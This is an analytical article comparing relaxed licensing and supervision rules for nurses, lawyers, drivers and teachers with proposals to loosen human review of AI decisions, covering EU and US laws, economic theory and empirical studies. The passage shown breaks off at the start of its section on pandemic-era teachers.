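# What relaxed professional requirements reveal about loosening human oversight of AI

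## What licensing, supervision and human review of AI require

Occupational licensing reserves certain work for people who have met a government standard. Many licensed professions also have rules about who must oversee whom. Governments have often suspended such rules in emergencies or abolished them for good, and researchers have measured what then happened to patients, clients and pupils. Lawmakers now face a related choice about whether a person must check an AI system's decision before it takes effect. The research on professions is one of the few sources of evidence on this choice, though most of it comes from the United States and much of it concerns medicine.

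Nurse practitioners, who are registered nurses with a graduate degree and further clinical training, may prescribe in some US states only under an agreement with a physician. In others they have full practice authority, the legal right to treat and prescribe without physician supervision. An AI system could also prescribe unsupervised. A patient would ask it to renew a blood-pressure drug, and the software would check the record and send the order to a pharmacy without a physician looking at it. State and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed medical professionals, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), but legislators in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services, and Utah has begun pilots that could end in prescribing without human review. Supervising nurse practitioners and checking software may do different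 things, so finding that patients came to no harm when physicians stopped the first would not by itself show that they would come to none when physicians stop the second.

### Screening the worker and checking the work

An entry requirement is a degree, exam, training period or licence that the law requires before a person can do a job. Regulators use it to screen workers, then mostly leave their individual decisions alone. Scope of practice is the list of tasks that the law lets a licensed profession perform. It is why a pharmacist can dispense a renewed prescription but typically cannot authorize the renewal (Tanner, 2026, *States split on regulating AI in medicine*).

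A supervision requirement is a rule that a professional may work only if another professional oversees the work. Some rules require a supervising physician to co-sign every order, while others require only reading a sample of charts each month or being reachable by telephone. Governments can repeal either kind of rule or suspend it temporarily through a waiver, usually in an emergency.

A human-review mandate, also called a human-in-the-loop mandate, requires a person to approve an AI's decision or be able to stop it. A reviewer is a person who checks the work of an AI or a junior professional.

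Human review of AI resembles professional supervision more closely than it resembles licensing. Abolishing an entry requirement brings in workers who are in the job only because the requirement was relaxed, and any harm comes mainly from their being less able than the people who would otherwise have done the work. Ending supervision can leave the same nurse practitioner treating the same patients without a supervisor to check the work. Repealing a human-review mandate similarly leaves the AI in place but removes the person who could have corrected it. The match is imperfect because a nurse practitioner who loses a supervisor has still passed the entry requirements, while an AI may have faced no equivalent test. Some current AI mandates also work more like entry requirements.

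### The mandates as they stand in December 2026

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is a broad human-review mandate that does not yet apply. It covers "high-risk" systems, which include certain uses of AI in biometrics, critical infrastructure and employment. The European Commission's *Article 14* text requires the provider of such a system to design it so that human overseers can understand its limitations, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it with a stop button or a similar procedure. The provider must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

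In professional terms this is loose supervision, because a person must be able to step in but doesn't have to approve each decision. The rule is much tighter for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the organization using the system acts on it, although EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

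It is uncertain whether the looser rule will produce real checking. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the provider must make overseers aware of automation bias, but the bias arises in the organization that uses the system. That organization has a separate duty, under Article 26, to appoint competent overseers. Laux and Ruschemeier also expect enforcement to be hard, because for many decisions nobody can establish what an unbiased overseer would have decided.

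The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. That regulation has been in force since 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in products, according to a Council of the EU statement carried by EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*.

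American laws on health insurance are narrower and already in force. Insurers often require approval before they will pay for a treatment, a step known as prior authorization, and many now use software to process the requests. California's SB 1120 took effect on 1 January 2025, according to OPEN MINDS's *California Requires AI-Assisted Medical Necessity Decisions To Be Supervised*. California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues, to deny or modify a request for reasons of medical necessity. The restriction does not cover approvals, so it guards against wrongful refusals but not against payment for care that a patient did not need.

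Arizona's law is in effect a supervision requirement. Since 1 July 2026, a medical director must individually review each medical-necessity denial before the insurer issues it. Earlier drafts concerned the use of AI, according to the AMA (American Medical Association), but the final law simply requires the review. According to the Arizona House of Representatives summary, the director may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. Under that wording, the director must apply the same independent judgment to a recommendation from a junior colleague as to one from an algorithm.

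More states are adopting such laws. Washington's took effect on 11 June 2026, according to the National Law Review, and RISE's *AI health insurance laws* counts seven states that set new rules in 2026. But KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) explains that most workers with employer coverage belong to self-insured plans, in which the employer pays the claims, and that federal law generally exempts these plans from most state insurance laws, which limits the reach of the state rules. Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of the federal program for older Americans, has its own rule that a health professional must review denials based on medical necessity. KFF also describes a Trump administration proposal that Congress override "cumbersome" state AI laws, which could nullify the state mandates.

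State limits on AI therapy mostly work differently, by reserving the task for licensed people. Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. Counts vary with the definition. Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, finds six states with laws aimed at such tools, including Utah but not Colorado or Maine. Illinois's law, in force since August 2025, bars AI from conducting therapy, which resembles an entry requirement that no machine can meet. It also requires supervision, since a licensed therapist may use AI to draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it.

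California will apply a similar limit to medicine more widely when AB 1979 takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill requires clinics and hospitals to take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed providers keep their independent judgment when they use an AI's output, according to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*. It also bars AI from independently performing clinical functions that need a licence, as the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) describes it.

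A federal bill, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025 (H.R. 238), would instead let an AI system count as a "practitioner" eligible to prescribe drugs. A state would have to authorize the system to prescribe, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would have to have approved, cleared or authorized it, according to PolicySoup's *Healthy Technology Act of 2025*. These are entry requirements, with the FDA's decision in place of the exam and the state's authorization in place of the licence. The bill does not address supervision. It also does not specify which drugs or settings it covers, or whether a physician must review the prescriptions, according to ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025).

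H.R. 238 is far from becoming law. Legisletter's *H.R. 238*, updated in April 2026, shows no cosponsors and no action since Representative David Schweikert of Arizona introduced the bill on 7 January 2025. His 2023 version never left committee, and this one will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Another bill in Congress has the opposite aim. According to Skeete's *Doctors Not AI Act of 2026*, it would require a licensed professional to personally decide any insurance denial that involves medical judgment, and would forbid insurers to presume that an AI's output is valid.

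### What a reviewer adds

All of these review rules assume that the reviewer improves the decisions. Whether that is true depends on the catch rate, which is the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer corrects, and on how often the reviewer makes a wrong override, which is changing a correct decision to an incorrect one.

Suppose an AI decides 1,000 requests and gets 50 of them wrong. A reviewer with a catch rate of 60% corrects 30. If the same reviewer also spoils 10 of the 950 correct decisions, 20 old errors remain and 10 new ones join them, so review has cut the total from 50 to 30. In general, let *e* be the AI's error rate, *c* the catch rate and *w* the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overrides. Removing the reviewer then adds

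*ec* − (1 − *e*)*w*

errors per decision. The result depends heavily on how good the AI is. If it errs on only 10 requests in 1,000 and the reviewer behaves as before, review removes 6 errors and adds about 10, and the public would be slightly better off without it. Automation bias matters because it lowers *c*. A reviewer who approves everything has a catch rate of zero and makes no wrong overrides, so repealing the mandate would change no decisions at all. The formula does treat all errors as equal, which they are not: one fatal prescription caught in time may justify many needless queries.

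Outside an experiment, researchers seldom know which decisions were wrong, so they often have to use the reversal rate, the share of re-examined decisions that are overturned. This rate can mislead because people tend to appeal when they expect to win. A reversal rate of 80% among a handful of appeals does not mean that 80% of all decisions were wrong.

### How researchers isolate the effect of a rule

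Comparing places that have a rule with places that lack it is rarely enough to show the rule's effect. States that let nurse practitioners work independently may be poorer or more rural, or have fewer doctors, and their patients may fare differently for those reasons. Researchers have several ways to account for such differences.

A **natural experiment** is a change, made for reasons unrelated to the research, that lets researchers compare similar people with and without a rule. For example, when a pandemic cancels a licensing exam, that year's candidates enter the profession without a test that their predecessors had to pass. Researchers can then see what the rule does under ordinary working conditions, provided nothing else important changed at the same time.

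A **difference-in-differences** study compares the change in places where a rule changed with the change over the same period in places where it didn't. Suppose a state ends physician supervision and its rate of avoidable hospital admissions falls from 50 to 47 per 1,000 people, while the rate in neighbouring states that kept the rule falls from 52 to 48. The rate fell by 3 in the first state and by 4 in its neighbours, so the estimated effect of ending supervision is one extra admission per 1,000 people. The method can show a law's average effect on a whole population, provided that the rates in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law. That average can be small even when the harm to the few people whose care changed is larger.

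The **instrumental variable** method uses something close to chance that affects who provides the care but doesn't otherwise affect the result, such as which staff are on duty when a patient arrives. Suppose 50% of patients see a nurse practitioner on some days and 20% on others, and readmission rates are 6.3% and 6.0% respectively. Seeing a nurse practitioner instead of a physician would then raise the readmission rate by one percentage point (the 0.3-point difference in readmissions divided by 0.3, the difference in the share of patients seeing a nurse practitioner). The method can show the effect of changing the provider, but only for patients whose provider depended on who was on duty, so it provides little evidence about the severe cases that always go to a physician.

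In a **randomised trial**, researchers assign people to one arrangement or the other by lot, which makes the groups alike on average, even in ways that nobody measured. Of all study designs, a trial can show cause and effect most clearly, but only for the people and period it covers. It can also miss rare harms. If a trial follows 300 patients and none of them dies, the true death rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100.

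### Two opposed expectations

One expectation is that human-review mandates can be relaxed, as many professional rules have been, with little harm to the public. This view draws on a familiar criticism of licensing, set out in a July 2026 post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, that a licence may assure quality but also lets people already in a job limit their competition and raise their own pay. The post cites work by the economists Joshua Gottlieb and Sean Nicholson, who report that the US population over 64 grew by 140% between 1980 and 2025 while first-year places in traditional medical schools grew by 34%. On this view, if relaxing professional rules widened access and did little measurable harm, requiring a clinician to approve each AI decision may also protect clinicians more than patients. Professional interests are present in the AI debate. The California Nurses Association's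 sponsorship of AB 1979 may reflect concern for patients, for nurses' jobs, or for both. Delay can also harm patients, since someone who cannot get an appointment may go without a routine drug.

An opposing view is that AI differs too much from people for the comparison to hold. A nurse practitioner who gains full practice authority has years of training, has passed exams and can lose a licence, so studies of that change measure the effect of removing one safeguard while several others remain. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, and other experts told ABC News that they do not oppose AI prescribing but want it to meet standards as rigorous as those for human doctors. On this view, the findings about nurse practitioners are weak evidence about an AI system that has met no such standard and whose mistakes may repeat across every clinic that uses it. The objection is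 serious, but it does not establish that AI needs more review than a person does. An AI with a high error rate would need more review, but an AI might need less if it makes mistakes less often than its reviewers wrongly override it.

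## What economic theory predicts when a requirement is removed

Economists have debated the effects of removing professional requirements for decades, mostly for licences. Defenders of licensing expect removal to hurt the public, because buyers can't tell good practitioners from bad ones. Critics expect it to help, because the requirement kept prices high and left some people with no service. Both sides' models describe rules about who may enter a profession, so they apply only partly to human review.

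### Why a minimum standard can help

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used second-hand cars to show how a market can collapse when buyers cannot judge quality before they pay. In his example, the quality of cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at exactly its quality, and a buyer would value it at one and a half times its quality, so every car should be sold. But buyers see only the price. At a price of 1, owners offer only the cars they value at 1 or less. The average quality of those cars is 0.5, so the average car is worth 0.75 to a buyer and nobody will pay 1 for it. At a lower price, owners withdraw the better cars and the average car is again worth only three-quarters of its price to a buyer, so no trade takes place at any price.

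A minimum standard can repair this market. Suppose an inspector bars every car with a quality below 1. At a price of 2, all the remaining owners will sell. The average quality is then 1.5, which makes the average car worth 2.25 to a buyer, so people buy. The standard also prevents someone who wanted a cheap car of quality 0.5 from buying one, even though that buyer and the owner could both have gained from the sale. Akerlof listed the licensing of doctors, lawyers and barbers among the institutions that reduce uncertainty about quality, along with guarantees, brand names and chains.

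Leland (1979) analyzed licensing requirements as minimum standards and found that they raise welfare in some markets. *Licensing, Market Entry Regulation* (Svorny, 1997) illustrates the reasoning with physicians. If patients cannot tell which physicians are best, all physicians must charge the same fee, and the most talented people choose careers that pay more for their ability. A minimum standard excludes the least skilled and raises fees, which attracts more capable people. Leland also warned that a profession allowed to set its own standard will probably set it too high.

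Later theorists showed how much this result depends on its assumptions. In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Metzger found that it can fail if better suppliers give up less by staying in the market than worse ones do. Jonathan Berk told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2018) that prices already fall to account for charlatans, so forcing them out reduces competition and can leave consumers paying more than the extra quality is worth to them.

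Shapiro (1986), in *Investment, Moral Hazard, and Occupational Licensing*, treated a licence as a minimum investment in training. A well-trained professional finds it easier to do a job properly, so is less tempted to cut corners. In his model, licensing benefits consumers who value quality highly and harms those who would have preferred something cheaper. It can raise total welfare only if buyers cannot observe training. If buyers can observe it, the requirement makes some people worse off and nobody better off.

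Leland's and Shapiro's models both imply that some of the harm from repealing a requirement would appear slowly. New people can start work within weeks, but it takes years for talented students to choose other careers or for professionals to train less. A study of a waiver that lasted a few months would miss this slower harm.

### How a licence can leave people worse off

Milton Friedman devoted a chapter of *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) to the case against licensing. A law that reserves medical practice for physicians has to define medical practice, and Friedman thought the definition covered far too much. He wrote that technicians and other skilled people without "Cadillac medical training" could do many of the reserved tasks perfectly well (quoted on the blog Healthcare Economist).

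According to Svorny's summary of George Stigler's 1971 work, legislators are most likely to pass such a restriction when a small group of practitioners gains a great deal and can organise easily, while each customer loses too little to resist. Carollo, Hicks and colleagues (2022), in *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States*, tested this idea on state laws passed between 1870 and 2020. After an occupation formed a state professional association, its probability of being regulated rose by about 15 percentage points within five years. But states also licensed occupations earlier, and more often, when the work could plausibly endanger the public. A profession's lobbying for a rule is therefore weak evidence that the rule is useless.

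The critics' most important point for safety is that people who cannot afford a licensed worker may do something more dangerous. Svorny's example is householders who attempt their own electrical repairs. Suppose 100 households need rewiring. Without licensing, all of them hire electricians, who leave a fire hazard in 2% of jobs, for a total of 2 hazards. With licensing, the electricians' rate falls to 1%, but the price rises so much that 20 households do the work themselves and create a hazard in 8% of cases. The electricians then leave 0.8 hazards on average and the householders 1.6, for a total of 2.4. A researcher who inspected only the electricians' work would wrongly report that licensing had made homes safer.

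Whether anything like this happens depends on how much a licence raises prices and how much it improves quality. Cox and Foster reviewed the evidence for the Federal Trade Commission and concluded that licensing often raises prices and that many restrictions do not appear to improve quality.

### An estimate of the overall effect

Kleiner and Soltas (2022), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, tried to weigh the costs of licensing against its benefits in a single estimate. They studied occupations that some US states license and others do not, such as opticians, dental assistants and electricians, and compared places where different shares of workers held a licence. Moving an occupation from fully unlicensed to fully licensed raised wages by about 15% and hours per worker by 3%, and reduced employment by 29%.

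They did not measure quality directly. They inferred it from willingness to pay, which they in turn inferred from how much of a service people go on buying after its price rises. Suppose licensing raises a price by 10%, and buyers normally cut their purchases by 3% for each 1% increase. Purchases should fall by about 30%. If they fall by only 15%, buyers must think the licensed service worth about 5% more than the unlicensed one. In general, for small changes,

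change in willingness to pay = change in price + (change in quantity ÷ *ε*),

where *ε* is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. Kleiner and Soltas took a value of 3 for *ε* from a range in earlier research. They inferred the effect on workers in a similar way. If higher wages more than repaid the cost of the training, more people would enter the occupation, but fewer did.

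By this estimate, consumers' higher valuation of the services offset about 80% of the price increase, and higher wages covered about 60% of workers' costs for the required training. The net loss was about 12% of occupational surplus, the total benefit that workers and consumers get from trade in that occupation's services. Workers bore about 70% of the loss and consumers 30%. The estimate of the loss is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a range of roughly 1% to 22%, and consumers' share is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

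The result favours repeal in occupations that only some states license, but it does not apply directly to physicians or lawyers, whom every state licenses. Kleiner and Soltas found that buyers value a licence more in occupations that more states license. Extending that pattern to occupations licensed everywhere, they estimated that licensing raises willingness to pay by about 50%, enough to make it beneficial overall.

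Willingness to pay also leaves out harm to third parties and any danger that buyers underestimate. Kleiner and Soltas calculated that benefits to third parties would have to be about as large as the benefits to buyers to reverse their main result, which they considered implausible for the occupations they studied. Underestimated danger is a more serious omission in medicine, where patients often cannot tell whether a safeguard protected them and an insurer may be paying. What patients buy is therefore weak evidence of how much safety a second check provides.

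### Why the marginal entrant matters

Repealing a requirement changes little at first for a customer who keeps the same electrician. The immediate risk comes from jobs that go to marginal entrants, workers who entered the occupation only because the state relaxed the requirement. Their error rate can be very different from the average.

Suppose licensed workers make a serious mistake in 2% of jobs on average, and the weakest of them in 4%. Among people who fail the licensing exam, the rate runs from 4% to 15%. Lowering the pass mark slightly would admit people with a rate near 4%, which is worse than average but no worse than that of the weakest licensed workers. Abolishing the exam could also admit people with a rate of 15%. The harm depends on who would otherwise have done the work. If a worker with a 4% rate replaces one with a 2% rate, there are 2 more serious mistakes in every 100 jobs.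 If the same worker replaces householders who would have done the work themselves with an 8% rate, there are 4 fewer.

People who enter an occupation only once a requirement is removed may still be competent, because a long training requirement may mainly deter those who doubt they will stay in the job long enough to make the training worthwhile. Kleiner and Soltas found that licensing cut employment by 51% among the quarter of workers whose demographic groups change occupation most often, but made essentially no difference among the half whose groups change least. The effect on wages was similar in the most and least mobile groups, which suggests that the people licensing deterred were not much less productive than those who stayed. An exam may work differently, because it selects for knowledge more directly than a training period does.

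A real difference can also be hard to detect when few new workers enter. Suppose existing workers have a 2% error rate and repeal brings in workers with a 4% rate. If the new workers make up 5% of the workforce, the overall rate rises only to 2.1%. Many studies would be too small to detect that change, even though the new workers' customers face twice the risk of an error.

### What can replace a licence

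The harm weak entrants do also depends on what other safeguards remain. Employers can refuse to hire them or restrict what they do. Svorny noted that a US medical licence does not confine a physician to one specialty, so no licensing law stops an ophthalmologist from performing heart surgery. She argued that the case for medical licensing had weakened because courts were holding hospitals liable for physicians' misconduct, and hospitals had responded with serious peer review and better records of how each physician practised.

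Liability has limits, however, because a person who harms a patient may have too little money to pay damages, or may hide it. Svorny's own defence of licensing rests on this point. A physician who loses a licence also loses the return on years of training, which can be a heavier penalty than a court can collect. Losing a voluntary certificate would be a lighter penalty, because the physician could keep working.

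Customer ratings may also substitute for licensing. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2019) studied more than a million requests for work on an American home-improvement website. Professionals could upload proof of a licence, which the site displayed after a verification delay of nearly random length. The researchers could therefore compare the same professional's chances of being hired just before and just after the licence appeared. Displaying the licence had no detectable effect on those chances, but a first review increased them. Stricter state licensing rules were associated with higher prices and less competition, and had no detectable effect on customers' ratings or on how likely they were to use the site again.

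Ratings work only for things customers notice. Farronato and colleagues acknowledge that their measures could miss hidden defects, long-term dangers and very rare but serious mistakes. A customer can see a badly painted wall, but a patient who has a stroke two years after a poor choice of blood-pressure drug may never link it to the drug. The evidence from this website therefore supports relaxing rules for decorators much more strongly than for prescribers.

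### The cost and benefit of removing a reviewer

Ending supervision or human review brings in no marginal entrants, so what matters is which errors the reviewer was correcting, which ones the reviewer was causing, and how much the review delayed or prevented treatment. The error count given earlier, *ec* − (1 − *e*)*w*, treats all errors as equal and ignores delay. Adding a cost for each gives

added harm per case = *p*·*c*·*L* − (1 − *p*)·*w*·*M* − *D*.

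*p* is the error rate before review (*e* in the earlier formula), *c* is the catch rate, and *L* is the harm from an uncaught error. *w* is the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overrides, and *M* is the harm from each wrong override. *D* is the average harm per case from the delay and lost access that review causes. A positive result means that removing the reviewer makes the public worse off. The formula is a way to compare different kinds of evidence and does not come from the economic literature.

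Suppose a reviewer catches 40% of errors and wrongly overrides 1% of correct decisions. Assume that an uncaught error does 100 units of harm, a wrong override does 20, and, for now, review causes no delay. If the error rate is 2%, the reviewer prevents 0.02 × 0.4 × 100 = 0.8 units of harm per case and causes 0.98 × 0.01 × 20 = 0.196. Removing the reviewer therefore adds 0.604 units of harm per case. If the error rate is only 0.2%, the reviewer prevents 0.08 units and causes about 0.2, so removal reduces harm by about 0.12 units per case. The harm prevented equals the harm caused at an error rate of about 0.5%.

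The table shows how far the answer moves when one other quantity changes. All the numbers are invented.

| Error rate | Other change | Effect of removing the reviewer, per case |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | Adds 0.604 units of harm |
| 0.2% | None | Saves about 0.12 |
| 2% | Catch rate falls from 40% to 10% | Adds 0.004 |
| 0.2% | An uncaught error does 1,000 units of harm, not 100 | Adds about 0.60 |
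| 2% | Delay and lost access cost 0.7 units per case | Saves about 0.10 |

Whether the reviewer is worth keeping therefore depends on how severe the errors are and how many of them the reviewer catches, as well as on how often they occur. The last row represents Friedman's and Svorny's concern about people who go without a service. The delay cost would be 0.7, for example, if review kept one patient in ten from getting a treatment and each of those patients suffered 7 units of harm, far less than the 100 units from an uncaught error.

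The formula assumes that the error rate stays the same when the reviewer leaves, but it may rise, because practitioners may take less care once they no longer expect anyone to read the chart. If the rate rises from *p* to *p′*, the added harm grows by (*p′* − *p*)*L*. With *L* at 100, a rise from 2% to 2.5% would add 0.5 units per case to the 0.604 in the first example. The formula also gives only an average, so it cannot distinguish scattered errors from a single fault that affects thousands of cases at once, a difference that matters when software replaces people.

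Different kinds of study measure different parts of this calculation. Research on abolished and waived entry requirements compares the error rates of people who did and did not have to meet them, so it provides evidence about *p* but almost none about *c*. Comparisons of patients assigned by chance to a nurse practitioner or a physician measure *pL* rather than *p* alone, since researchers usually observe deaths and readmissions, not the mistakes behind them. Studies of state laws that ended physician supervision come closest to measuring the whole result, including *D* and any change in how carefully people work. They cannot separate these parts, so a finding of no effect could mean that supervisors caught few errors or that better access made up for the errors they no longer caught.

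Failures of automated systems that ran without reviewers can show how large *L* becomes, and reversal rates give a rough, often biased estimate of *p*. Withdrawing review in stages, as in Utah, can provide an estimate of *p* in advance if physicians record how often they disagree with the software and are usually right when they do. Experiments in which researchers already know the correct answers can measure *c* and *w* directly. Observation alone cannot settle *L* and *M*, because weighing a death against a month without treatment requires a value judgement.

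## Abolished and waived entry requirements for lawyers, drivers and teachers

The effect of an entry requirement is hard to measure, because someone who fails a licensing exam normally never practises. Researchers need cases where a government changed the rule, or where people with and without a licence do the same job in the same place. They have found such cases among American lawyers, Uber drivers and schoolteachers. In each case, workers who had skipped a requirement looked much like those who had met it. But among lawyers and teachers, the comparison became less favourable over time to those who had skipped it.

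### Lawyers admitted without a bar exam

Nearly every US state requires law graduates to pass a bar exam, a written test lasting two or three days, before they can practise. Many states once had a diploma privilege, which let graduates of certain law schools skip the exam. Mississippi, Montana, South Dakota and West Virginia, where the privilege covered one school each, withdrew it in the 1980s. In *Does the Bar Exam Protect the Public?*, Rozema (2021) used a difference-in-differences design to compare graduates of the four schools who were licensed before the change with those licensed after it. The control group was lawyers in nearby states with unchanged rules.

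He measured quality by whether a state disciplinary body had publicly sanctioned the lawyer for misconduct. Within ten years, 1.7% of the lawyers who had skipped the exam had been sanctioned. He gives a range of 0.8% to 2.0% for those who had passed it, according to the conclusion reprinted in TaxProf Blog's *Rozema* (2021). A gap opened in the second decade. After 25 years, 5.1% of those who had skipped the exam had been sanctioned, compared with 3.9% of those who had passed it, a difference of 12 lawyers in every 1,000.

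These states imposed a requirement, and abolishing one may not have the opposite effect. A law school whose graduates must start taking an exam may teach the tested subjects more thoroughly or turn away weaker applicants. It might keep those changes if the exam were later abolished, in which case abolition would do less harm than Rozema's figures suggest. Abolition could do more harm than they suggest if schools relaxed their standards once their graduates no longer faced an outside test.

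The exam may not be the main cause of the gap. Markovic (2022) points out in *Protecting the Guild or Protecting the Public?* that all four states introduced a separate ethics exam at about the same time, and that one also tightened its checks on applicants' character. Markovic cites Rozema's estimate, from other work, that the ethics exam lowered misconduct by 20%. The fall from 5.1% to 3.9% is about 24%, so the ethics exam could account for most of it.

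Arithmetic also suggests that the bar exam did not produce the whole gap by keeping bad lawyers out. An older national study that Markovic cites found that about 95% of graduates from accredited law schools eventually passed. If the exam permanently excluded the other 5%, about 28% of them would have had to receive a sanction for the overall rate to be 3.9% without them and 5.1% with them. That is seven times the rate among everyone else. If the exam excluded 10%, the figure would still be about 16%. Such rates are possible but high. Studying for the exam may have made some candidates better lawyers, or the other rule changes may have caused much of the gap.

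Markovic finds the timing suspicious too, since a test at the start of a career should make the most difference early on. But lawyers tend to be disciplined late in their careers, and the average lawyer in the Wisconsin disciplinary cases he collected had practised for more than 23 years. When few lawyers of either kind receive sanctions in their first decade, a real difference between them is hard to detect.

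Public sanctions are a poor measure of how well lawyers serve their clients. Disciplinary bodies dismiss about 87% of complaints before a hearing, and many states deal with some misconduct privately. Clients often cannot tell that their lawyer has made a mistake, so a lawyer who drafts a faulty will may do serious harm without ever appearing in disciplinary records. In a study of Connecticut that Markovic cites, only 4% of violations concerned competence, while the most common ones included poor communication, lack of diligence, and problems with fees and the handling of clients' property.

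Wisconsin still has a diploma privilege, which allows a comparison within one state. Graduates of its two law schools, Marquette and the University of Wisconsin, can practise without taking the bar exam, while graduates of schools elsewhere usually have to pass it. Markovic reviewed 666 public disciplinary decisions from 2005 to 2019. Lawyers with the diploma privilege made up 62.9% of active lawyers and 62.0% of disciplinary cases. When he left out disciplined lawyers who now practise in other states, the diploma-privilege share of cases was 64.0%. Wisconsin does not require either group to take the ethics exam, so this comparison comes closer than Rozema's to isolating the effect of the bar exam.

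It has a different weakness, because lawyers were not randomly assigned to the two routes. Graduates of out-of-state schools may work in different kinds of firm, which matters because lawyers who work alone or in small firms receive more than 90% of discipline, by one count that Markovic cites. He also compared Wisconsin with other states. Between 2015 and 2017, its lawyers drew 7.4 complaints a year per 100 lawyers, against an average of 7.3, and disciplinary authorities charged them about half as often as average. These figures are harder to interpret, since complaint rates ran from 4.2 in Delaware to 17.8 in Arizona, and both states require the exam. Local procedures probably explain much of that spread.

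Some evidence favours the exam. In a study by Jeffrey Kinsler that Markovic reviews, Tennessee lawyers who passed on their second attempt were twice as likely to face discipline as those who passed on their first. The Connecticut researchers saw a similar pattern, but exam results no longer predicted discipline once they accounted for each lawyer's grades and law school. The exam seems to detect a real difference between candidates that law schools have largely detected already. If so, abolishing the exam is fairly safe as long as the schools keep their standards, but the finding offers little guidance about a profession with no such schools.

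### Uber drivers with and without a licence

Lawyers are hard to compare partly because clients choose them. In *Occupational Licensing of Uber Drivers*, Hall, Hicks and colleagues (2026) were able to make a closer comparison in two places because Uber passengers do not choose their drivers.

Until May 2017, Houston required Uber drivers to hold an occupational licence and pass a fingerprint-based background check. A Texas law then overrode the city's rules, so people could start driving without the licence. Companies still had to run local, state and national criminal background checks every year, though without fingerprints, according to Planetizen. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 100* also requires the app to show passengers the driver's name, picture and number plate before they get into the car.

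The other place was New Jersey, where passengers may get a driver from either side of the state border. Drivers based in New York City need a licence that costs at least $2,000 to obtain. They must take a defensive-driving course, a class on wheelchair-accessible vehicles and a 24-hour course for hired drivers, and pass a fingerprint check. Drivers based in New Jersey need no occupational licence.

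Uber's software assigns each trip mainly to the driver who can reach the passenger soonest, whether or not that driver has a licence. If a licensed driver is three minutes away and an unlicensed driver is four, the licensed driver gets the trip, but a different sequence of traffic lights could have reversed the result. In an earlier version of the research, Hicks therefore used only trips for which exactly one of the two nearest drivers had a licence. Which of them was closer is nearly a matter of chance, so licensed and unlicensed drivers should have collected similar passengers for similar journeys. Assignment at Newark airport is even closer to a lottery. Hall and colleagues explained in an early draft that drivers there wait in a queue without knowing their place in it or which passenger they will get.

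For each trip the researchers had the passenger's rating, from one to five stars, and data from the driver's phone on how sharply the car braked and accelerated. They measured the share of braking and acceleration events that were hard, and whether that share exceeded 20% on a trip. These measures do not depend on anyone noticing a problem. The star ratings are less informative, because passengers gave five stars to about 86% of the US trips they rated between 2012 and 2017.

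Hall and colleagues found no consistent evidence that licensing improved ratings or driving in Houston or New Jersey. Houston drivers who joined after the licence requirement ended were indistinguishable from previously licensed drivers on both measures, despite marked differences in age and experience. The differences in the early draft's New Jersey data were small. Licensed drivers' ratings averaged about 0.05 stars lower than the unlicensed drivers' 4.77. Unlicensed drivers exceeded the 20% threshold for hard braking on 13.9% of their trips, and licensed drivers did so about 0.7 percentage points less often. The draft also covered a four-hour online driving course that Seattle and Tacoma required of new drivers. It concluded that, across all these places, licensing reduced the number of drivers and raised base prices but had little influence on passengers' satisfaction or safety.

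Near-random dispatch gives the two groups of drivers similar passengers and journeys, but the drivers themselves can still differ. This is the main objection in CLEAR's *Essays on historical and contemporary occupational licensing in the United States*, a review published in May 2026 by the US Labor Department's clearinghouse for employment research. It assessed the version in Hicks's 2022 doctoral dissertation, which compared about 83,000 Houston trips by previously licensed drivers with about 81,000 by drivers who had never held a licence. The licensed drivers in Houston had higher ratings but braked hard more often. In New Jersey, where Hicks had nearly 1.5 million trips, CLEAR reports that licensed drivers had lower ratings but drove more smoothly. CLEAR rated the causal evidence as low for both places, and said that differences in experience between the Houston groups were too large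 for statistical adjustment to remove.

This matters less for a passenger in Houston in 2017 who wanted to know whether the new drivers were worse than the old ones, because the comparison answers that directly for braking and ratings. A city deciding whether the licence itself improves driving has the much harder task of separating its effect from the effects of age and experience. The 2026 paper adds instrumental variable estimates, which also showed no consistent benefit.

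A more basic limitation is that the Houston licence was not mainly a test of driving. Its fingerprint check was meant to keep out people with a dangerous criminal history, and a driver who brakes gently may still assault a passenger. Even if none of the roughly 81,000 trips by unlicensed drivers had ended in an assault, the true rate could still have been as high as 1 in 27,000 trips. The study is good evidence that the licence did little for everyday driving, but weak evidence about the crimes the fingerprint check was meant to prevent. Uber also has a commercial interest in the result. It supplied the data, and Jonathan Hall worked there when he and his co-authors wrote the early draft, although Hicks and Kleiner were not under contract to the company.

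### Teachers hired on pandemic licences

When schools and test centres closed in 2020, most American states temporarily relaxed their rules for new teachers. *The Pandemic Learning Project* (Beach, King and Rotherham, 2025) estimates that more than 100,000 people may have started teaching under the changed rules. Teachers are a useful case because schools record how principals rate them and how their pupils progress.

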